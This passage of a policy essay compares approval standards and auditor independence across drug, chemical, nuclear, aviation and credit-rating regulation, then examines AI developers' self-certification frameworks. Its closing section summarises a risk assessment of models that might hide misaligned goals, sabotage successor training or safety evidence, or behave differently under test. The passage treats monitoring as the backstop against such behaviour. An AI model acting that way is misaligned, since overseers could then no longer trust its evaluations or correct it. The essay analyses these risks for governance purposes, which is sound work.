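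That is the preponderance standard, and the agency eventually met it. It first issued the limit of one part per million in 1978, then issued it again in 1987 with estimates of how many workers would die at each level. The pre-1978 limit stayed in force while the agency gathered the proof. Workers bore the risk of this delay because the burden was on the regulator, much as patients have to wait when the burden is on a drug company.

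The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos went worse. The agency began work on the ban in 1979, convened a panel that reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost all products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future lives, and cost $450–800 million, or about $2–5 million per life. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban for lack of substantial evidence.

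The drug law uses the same phrase, but with the opposite effect. A drug company without substantial evidence can't sell its drug, whereas the EPA couldn't stop companies from selling asbestos because it lacked such evidence. The Fifth Circuit said the standard required only "something less than the weight of the evidence". But the law required the EPA to show that each milder measure, such as warning labels, wouldn't be enough, and the agency had compared a total ban only with doing nothing. For the next quarter of a century, it never tried to ban an existing chemical under that section.

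Many environmentalists concluded that requiring the EPA to weigh costs against benefits had made the law useless. Rothschild, who went through the EPA's archives, disagrees. She blames the failure of the asbestos ban on a quarrel with the White House budget office over which agency should deal with asbestos, and on the EPA's refusal to put figures on many of the deaths and illnesses it expected to prevent. She argues that the EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had. If she is right, the law made the EPA's task hard but not impossible, and the ban failed partly because the EPA argued its case badly.

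Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the EPA may no longer consider costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and it no longer has to find the least burdensome remedy. In March 2024, 35 years after its first asbestos ban, the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. Rothschild thinks reformers fixed the wrong thing, because regulators have to estimate harm under any test.

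The change for new chemicals was simpler and probably more important. Before 2016 a company notified the EPA and could start production after 90 days unless the agency acted. Now it has to wait until the agency finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. If the agency doesn't have enough information to make that finding, it must restrict the chemical until the company supplies the information.

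The European Union's chemicals law, which took effect in 2007, has the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide data on it, even if it was on sale before the law. This is weaker than the American rule in one way, although it sounds stricter, because the agency registers a substance without approving it. The agency at first checks only that the file is complete. It examines a minority of files closely, and has found important data missing from many of those. In the terms of the *Schaffer* case, the company carries the burden of production but usually not the burden of persuasion. It must justify each use only for a short list of the most dangerous substances.

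An AI law could make the same mistake by requiring developers to publish test results before release without requiring anyone to certify that the evidence is sufficient.

### Nuclear power

An American company that wants to run a reactor has to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasonable assurance that the public will have adequate protection. Reasonable assurance means well-grounded confidence, short of certainty. In 1976 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the term required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard in the open letter. In 2009 the commission refused to equate it with 95 per cent statistical confidence. In practice, applicants meet the standard by complying with detailed technical rules and persuading the commission's engineers on points the rules don't settle.

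The commission adopted numerical goals in 1986, under which accidents at a plant should add no more than a thousandth to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden accidental death. These goals guide the rules, but meeting them is not enough to get a licence. In 1987, the appeals court that had ruled in 1976 decided that the commission may not consider cost when it sets the level of adequate protection, but may do so when it asks for anything beyond that.

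Critics of the commission say that this system stalled the industry. President Trump made this argument in an executive order in May 2025. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors from 1954 to 1978 that companies went on to complete, but only two of those authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation.

The order leaves out other relevant history. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they expected and interest rates rose. The last of those orders came in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, which led to much stricter rules. Licensing also seems to have been a smaller problem than construction for the two recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their owners applied for licences in 2008 and got them in 2012, but the reactors started commercial service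 only in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same design received licences in 2012 and abandoned the reactors in 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

Critics can answer that regulation also raises construction costs. Designers had to strengthen the type of reactor built at Vogtle against the impact of an airliner, and builders needed approval for many changes on site. Nobody has cleanly separated these costs from those of bad management and lost skills. It is fair to say that the commission made reactors take longer and cost more, but not that faster approval would have led to many more of them.

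Congress and the president have nevertheless set deadlines. Under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, when a company wants to build an already approved reactor design beside an existing plant, the commission's staff must finish the safety review within 18 months, and the commission must decide within 25. The executive order goes further by requiring a final decision within 18 months on a new reactor of any type and within a year on extending the life of an old one. The commission bills applicants by the hour, and the order enforces its deadlines by capping what the commission can charge.

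Reviews have sped up. In May 2025 the commission approved a larger version of NuScale's small reactor ahead of schedule. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety evaluation for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27, though TerraPower needs a second licence before it can run the plant. Both reviews began before the order, so the order can't fully explain their speed. It is unknown whether the faster reviews are as careful. Researchers needed data on hundreds of drugs approved over 15 years to detect that faster drug reviews had reduced safety. Reactors are so few, and serious accidents so rare, that a similar study may never be possible.

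### Devices against perpetual deferral

A deadline does little unless something happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval is the worst consequence to choose for a dangerous product, because the company then gains whenever the agency is overworked. But a weak penalty achieves little. Since 2016 the EPA has had to refund a company's fee if it takes too long to review a new chemical, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022. The FDA's fees worked better but led to rushed decisions. An AI certifier could reduce that problem by counting a refusal as meeting the deadline, so that a reviewer who runs out of time can refuse instead of approving.

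A regulator that fixes its criteria in advance protects applicants from a changing standard. FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* lists the features of a proper trial, which the agency says scientists developed over years and now recognise as essential. A company can therefore plan a study knowing how reviewers will judge it. Fixing criteria early also helps regulators. One reason the asbestos ban failed was that the EPA revealed a method of estimating exposure only after its hearings had closed, so nobody could challenge it. However, criteria fit the technology they were written for. The NRC wrote most of its rules for water-cooled reactors, and companies with other designs have had to argue for exemptions one at a time.

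Staged approval lets a product proceed while evidence accumulates. In 1956 the NRC's predecessor allowed a company to start building the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its own expert advisers thought nobody had enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely. Unions sued, fearing that the government would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent its money. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the company was building at its own risk and the full safety finding could come later. The reactor got its licence and suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, which harmed nobody outside the plant. The unions' fear was reasonable, but regulators have sometimes been willing to stop a project late. In 1982 the NRC halted safety-related work on the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of poor quality control, when the plant was about 97 per cent complete,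 and its owners converted it to a coal plant.

Withdrawing a product that people already use is harder. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, if the company promises a further trial. This brought HIV drugs to patients years sooner. The FDA also used this process in 2011 to approve Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The promised trial failed to show a benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Approving an AI system in stages works only if the certifier can still stop the system at the end of each stage. This is possible when the system is limited to internal use or runs on the developer's own servers, but not after the model's weights are published.

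A refusal with reasons gives an applicant something to fix. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the reactor company Oklo because it didn't contain enough information about possible accidents, and invited the company to apply again. But an agency can always cite "insufficient information", so a reluctant one can refuse repeatedly on that ground. The agency therefore has to specify what information would be sufficient.

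Appeals can correct wrong refusals. In 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence to the Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the work. An appeal board ordered further hearings, the owner produced more evidence, and the plant got its licence later that year. A drug company that the FDA turns down can also ask for a hearing. FDA rules require the company to support any claim of effectiveness with well-controlled studies, so the appeal doesn't lower the standard. Appeals help less with delay because there is no decision to challenge, although a court can sometimes order an agency to make one. They also favour whoever can afford lawyers. Asbestos manufacturers had a strong reason to sue over the ban, while few of the people it would have saved could have known that they were at stake.

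### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drug regulators can fix their criteria in advance because they have a settled way to test whether a drug works. Researchers give it to some patients and not to similar others, and compare the results. There is no comparable way to test the claim that a frontier model won't cause a catastrophe. Testers disagree about which tasks indicate a dangerous ability and how long to search for it, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The "substantial evidence" standard in drug law took decades of work to define, and a law that applied it to AI developers today would lack an equivalent definition.

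AI models also change faster than drugs or reactors. A drug that passes a ten-month review remains the same molecule for as long as it is sold, and a reactor may run for 60 years. A frontier model could be out of date before such a review ended, and its developer could change the model, its tools and its safeguards during the review. The FDA faces a smaller version of this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker doesn't need a new approval for each change the plan covers. That suits updates whose effects the maker can predict, but a much more capable model would need a fresh review.

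The third difference is who gets hurt. Most of the risk from a new drug falls on patients who take it, usually on a doctor's advice, and volunteers in a trial agree to take it first. A frontier model could harm people who never used it or agreed to anything, and a certifier can't run a trial of a worldwide disaster. Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in this respect. Reactor engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown from well-understood physics and the measured failure rates of pumps and valves. Even so, five reactor cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The NRC's working target is one per 10,000. The reactors differed in design, so the comparison is rough, but the nuclear industry can check its estimates against a record. A certifier of frontier AI would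 have to rely on estimates of the worst harms that it couldn't check this way.

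## Experiments and case histories on certifiers' independence

Putting the burden of proof on a company does little good if the certifier is reluctant to find against it. The strongest evidence on how to overcome that reluctance comes from pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to send the state regulator an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would cost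 roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

### The Gujarat trial

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
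- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the college staff also checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

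Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent. Six months after the last audits, average pollution from the plants in that system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than from the other plants, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 per cent fall. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of this difference, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

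Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because only plants far over the limit expected a severe penalty if auditors reported honestly. The regulator cut off a plant's power or threatened to close it in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when the reading was only slightly over.

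### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. For example, an auditor who gets a higher fee but no re-checks can keep the money without auditing any better.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at plants under the new one, so neither better firms joining the scheme nor the firms' extra income can explain the difference. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations as soon as it began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change at that time might have caused the rise. The evidence for re-checks on their own is weaker.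 Auditors who had recently had a reading checked seemed to become more accurate at plants under the old system, but not at plants under the new one.

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a laboratory experiment, separated the effects of who chooses the auditor and who pays, which Gujarat had combined. Participants played auditors who judged a supplier's treatment of workers and similar matters from imperfect information. They were more lenient when the supplier had both chosen and paid them, especially if the information looked bad, but not when it had only paid them. The lenient auditors didn't think any better of the supplier's practices, and seem to have been returning a favour. This suggests that a company could safely pay for its own audit if somebody else picked the auditor. However, real auditors have a business to keep alive, so they might care more than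 the participants did about who pays them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Gujarat trial elsewhere, but an Italian reform offers a similar test. Mayors used to choose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. From 2012, as each auditor's term ended, the national government appointed a replacement at random. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared towns that switched early with those still waiting. The switch raised towns' budget surpluses by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent, mainly because they collected more property tax from people who had been avoiding it. The gains were larger where the previous auditor could still hope for reappointment, and they came mostly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, which the government wanted the audits to improve, rather than the honesty of the audit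 reports.

*Audit Centralization and Audit Quality* (Chu, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) studied six Chinese provinces that took over the budgets and staffing of city audit offices in 2016. The auditors then detected over 50 per cent more suspicious spending. The improvement also appeared in cities that kept their existing auditors, and was largest where the province took over the funding. Here the change in who paid does seem to have mattered, although the audit offices also got more money.

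Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the plant nor the regulator could choose the auditor. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, describes the new scheme but gives no measurements of how well it has worked. People who lose control over their auditors have a strong reason to keep asking for it back, and in 2019 large towns in Italy regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

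Audits of American companies are a possible counterexample, because companies hire and pay their own auditors. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) concluded that auditors' final opinions were extraordinarily accurate, even though inspectors recently found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. Both findings can be true, because an auditor can do too little work and still reach the right answer. If 98 per cent of companies kept honest accounts, an auditor who approved all of them without checking would be right 98 per cent of the time. An AI certifier could have an equally good record on ordinary systems and still approve a dangerous one.

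### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do part of its certification work. Selected Boeing employees check designs on the agency's behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

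Investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. According to Business Jet Traveler, the investigators also found cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf didn't pass on safety information they had. One of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016, but the concerns never reached the FAA or led to adequate design changes. On other safety questions, FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

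A committee appointed by the transport secretary, however, had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. Delegation clearly didn't cause Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots, but it meant that the people best placed to notice those mistakes could harm their careers by speaking up.

Congress changed the law on aircraft certification in December 2020. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reports that the FAA may no longer delegate the review of key safety features, must itself approve delegated employees individually, and must appoint advisers to supervise them. The law also makes it illegal to put undue pressure on these employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Companies must run annual anonymous surveys asking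 about such pressure, according to Aviation Week's *New Protections In Place For FAA Designees*.

Congress also removed an instruction to "delegate fully" certain functions to manufacturers, which *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447* lists among its deleted passages. It had added the instruction only in October 2018, 24 days before the first crash. The New York Times later reported that Boeing had lobbied for the 2018 law. The instruction came too late to affect the MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017, but it shows that policy was moving toward more delegation.

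Boeing still employs the people who check its work. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that the new structure was better, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff decisions. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. This lets the agency compare Boeing's inspections with its own, much as the re-checks in Gujarat allowed a comparison.

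### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging the borrowers, who could hire another agency if they disliked a rating.

According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had given that rating in 2006. The downgrades alone don't prove capture, because an honest agency with the same models would have made many of the same mistakes. House prices fell nationwide, which the agencies' models had treated as very unlikely.

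Studies that compare two ratings of the same thing are more convincing, and Duflo and colleagues cite two. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared how two teams at one agency rated bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that brought in business, and the gap between their ratings predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that charged borrowers with one that charged investors. The agency that charged borrowers gave the same companies higher ratings, and the difference grew when it had more business at stake.

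The clearest test of whether it matters who pays a certifier comes from the 1970s, when Moody's started charging borrowers for ratings before its rival Standard & Poor's did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while investors were still paying it. After Standard & Poor's also began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. This doesn't contradict the laboratory finding that payment alone is harmless, because borrowers were by then customers as well as payers.

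Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that competition made credit ratings worse. As a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were less useful for predicting default. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities, under a system similar to Gujarat's. The final law only told the financial regulator to study the idea, and the regulator never adopted it.

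### How capture works

Besides the influence of money and the power of appointment, a certifier's staff may hope to work for the companies they judge. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that rating analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not those of other companies. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) found that government lawyers who later joined firms defending financial companies had been, if anything, tougher in their earlier cases. Lawyers can impress future employers by winning cases, whereas analysts have little to gain from being known for harsh ratings.

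A certifier also depends on the company for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because officials who know they lack expertise turn to the large technology companies that have it. A company can exploit this dependence without bribing or threatening anyone. In an experiment described by the University of Florida (2025), managers who were deliberately misreporting their finances were more likely to be uncooperative with auditors. They correctly expected auditors to back off. Young auditors found the behaviour suspicious but felt anxious about following it up.

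Finally, people who work closely together may come to see things the same way. The Italian results fit this explanation, since auditors who lived further from the town had more effect. A shared outlook is hard to distinguish from friendship or a wish for reappointment. An honest certifier may also agree with a company because the company is right.

### How to prove it

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known theory of capture in 1971. He argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Each company has much at stake in an agency's decisions, while each member of the public has little, so companies put more effort into offering politicians money and votes. In return, they often want strict regulation, because demanding rules keep out new competitors. A captured AI certifier might therefore approve the largest developers' models too easily,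 or require evidence that only the largest developers could afford.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is a real threat but think people diagnose it too readily. Their favourite example is an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer advised a railway president against trying to have the new railway regulator abolished, predicting that it would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it proves only that one interested person expected capture.

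Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest required, in a form that others could disprove. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. A lenient decision that suits a company isn't enough to show capture, because it could be a mistake or a reasonable judgment.

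They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good. They suspect weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. Stigler's followers often called for deregulation on evidence of influence alone, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

The evidence from Gujarat comes close to meeting this test for auditors. The legal limit defines the public interest, the re-checks measure the departure from it, and the trial shows that the old arrangement caused most of the false reports, although nobody recorded a plant asking for one. The MAX case is less clear. FAA managers who overruled their engineers at Boeing's urging may have been captured, but other officials didn't know about the simulator test because it had been concealed from them.

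### Capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer what officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, many of whom depend on the industry for funding or data, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

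These interviews are useful for deciding where to look, but they don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard because they record what experts believe, not what happened to any particular rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006) came closer in a study of older regulation. They examined nearly 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules and found that agencies changed the final rules to suit business commenters, but not others. However, the businesses may sometimes have had better arguments.

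*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who could all lose income to AI, might put more pressure on a central regulator than AI companies do. If these groups captured the regulator, it would have a reason to keep asking for more evidence. Endlessly putting off a decision could then be a form of capture too. This is a prediction about a regulator that doesn't yet exist.

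Capture will be harder to prove in AI than in Gujarat. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again a week later, but nobody can measure the chance that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. If a certifier puts that chance at 1 in 10,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 100, it may be impossible to tell whether the certifier is captured, mistaken or right. That is a good reason to protect certifiers' independence from the start rather than wait for evidence that they have lost it.

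### Safeguards, ranked by evidence

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Cost when few people have the expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the company appoints the assessor | Strong: the Gujarat package, the Italian reform and the laboratory experiment | A random draw may pick someone less suitable |
| Random re-checks | Fairly strong: the Gujarat package, with weak evidence for re-checks alone | A second team needs the same skills and access |
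| Somebody other than the company pays | Mixed: ratings and Chinese audits support it, the laboratory experiment doesn't | The fund has to compete with AI companies' salaries |
| Publication | Thin: one Indian pilot | Little extra expertise, but some findings are dangerous to publish |
| Rival assessors | Conflicting | Several teams have to study the same system |
| Limits on job moves | Conflicting, and only indirect | Experts may refuse to become assessors |

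Random assignment works best with a large pool. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Suppose only eight teams in the world could assess a frontier model, and five were excluded because they had recently worked for its developer. The draw would be among three teams, or two if one were set aside for re-checks, and the developer could guess which would be chosen. Vannutelli's later analysis found that the Italian reform worked better when the auditors had more expertise, so filling the pool with independent but inexperienced people would lose some of the benefit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where a client's business takes long to learn. That preserves expertise but gives the two sides more time to become friendly.

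Re-checks rank second partly because of a trial from outside the auditing industry. Olken (2007) told randomly chosen Indonesian villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their road projects, instead of the usual 4 per cent chance, and missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. In AI, a second team could rerun a developer's tests or search independently for a dangerous ability. The team couldn't check the final judgment that the risk was acceptable, so an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would have to be based on test results rather than on that judgment.

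The Indian state of Maharashtra publicly rates plants' pollution from one to five stars. J-PAL reports that in a pilot, the regulator was more likely to take formal action against plants with a public rating. This suggests that publicity can pressure the regulator as well as the company.

Rival assessors help if the company can't choose between them. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the European Union within two, while the FAA waited until the third day. The foreign regulators could disagree without Boeing's approval. More competition made credit rating agencies, which needed their customers' approval, more lenient.

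Limits on job moves have the weakest support and may be the most burdensome in a small field. A two-year ban on working for AI developers would matter little to an assessor if universities and governments offered similar work, but many AI specialists would have to give up most of the available jobs. Such a ban could leave the certifier with fewer experts and make it more dependent on what developers told it. A narrower, less burdensome rule could require assessors to report any job talks with a developer and stop working on its systems during the talks.

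## AI developers as their own certifiers, and the outside reviews they allow

The largest AI developers mostly certify their own models. Their employees write the safety rules, test the models and advise the executives who make the decision. The companies also choose which outsiders to invite and what to show them. Gujarat's auditors worked for the plants they judged, but they were at least separate firms that the regulator could disqualify.

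By the end of 2025, twelve companies had each published a safety framework, which sets out the company's rules for judging whether a model's risks are manageable. Typically, the company names the abilities that could lead to mass harm, sets a threshold for each and tests its models for them. A model that reaches a threshold needs certain safeguards, and an officer or committee inside the company decides whether they are good enough.

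Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models at this level, Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous requests), controls who can get an exemption, pays outsiders to look for ways around the screening, and protects the model's weights from theft.

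### Three companies' standards

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case that risks are down to "manageable levels" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |
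| Who can overrule | In most cases nobody, though the board and a trust learn of the decision | The board | Nobody outside the company |

None of these standards includes a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't say how unlikely that harm must be. DeepMind's wording is almost the same as the open letter's and just as vague.

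Anthropic's "strong argument" standard is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone, though it expects to meet some of them. It promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, based on its own estimates of both.

### What the companies have changed

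Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the policy's main commitment was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with narrower commitments. If it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every rival that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched. Otherwise it may go ahead. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. It acknowledged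 that this hadn't happened yet.

A company that certifies itself can't answer this argument by stopping its rivals too, as a regulator with authority over every developer could. Anthropic restricts its own use of the argument by requiring both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the argument plays a major part in a decision. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

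Other changes are mixed. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. That allows better tests, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has failed. In 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to order an outside review and approve the reviewer, and began requiring public disclosure of every redaction. But it also narrowed the group of employees who must receive the full risk report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

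OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion, weapons, hacking and autonomy. The 2025 version dropped persuasion. It also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. But the new version also requires a written report on safeguards, in addition to one on abilities.

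DeepMind's 2024 framework set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, but later versions dropped that interval. The company has since added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, so that the reviews cover dangerous models even if customers can't buy them.

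### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The researchers published their reasoning and the passages they relied on for each of the 780 scores.

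Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could score much higher by adopting practices already in use.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody had listed yet. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. The companies often used phrases such as "may consider" when describing the most important actions, including pausing development.

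The scores have limits, several of which the researchers list. They checked whether companies had made each commitment in writing, but not how good it was or what the companies did in practice. Scoring also required judgment. The benchmark came from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring, so a company with a different but sensible approach could lose points. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for its policy before the 2026 rewrite, when the commitment to pause was still in force. The exact ranking therefore matters less than the finding that no company had clearly defined the level of risk it would refuse to accept.

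### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that Anthropic released in two forms on 9 November 2026. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer and is open to approved organisations. Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings to be "low".

Anthropic is concerned that a model with extensive access to important systems could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It thinks this is most plausible inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about its own safety.

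Anthropic rated this risk "very low" until August, when it raised the rating because of incidents in hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The article also says that Anthropic had a more powerful internal model that it didn't plan to release, but was not slowing development broadly. The company's policy doesn't specify what must happen when a rating gets worse.

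The judgment on Mythos 5.2 builds on the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, which resembles a safety case. In simplified form, the argument is:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed.
- The misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- A severe, hidden tendency to misbehave everywhere is "very unlikely".
- Misbehaviour that appears only in certain situations should do little harm.
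- If a model does misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic bases the third claim on four lines of evidence. It considers a hidden tendency "unlikely" given each of the first two, its experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones. It considers one "somewhat unlikely" given each of the other two, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and the way it trained the models. Together these can justify "very unlikely" only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. But if earlier models had also hidden their aims successfully, both the experience with them and the tests of the new models would be misleading.

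The last claim is weaker for the worst case, a model with a hidden tendency to misbehave everywhere. Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, so the low risk rating depends heavily on the third claim. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which can catch mistakes but isn't independent evidence that Claude is trustworthy.

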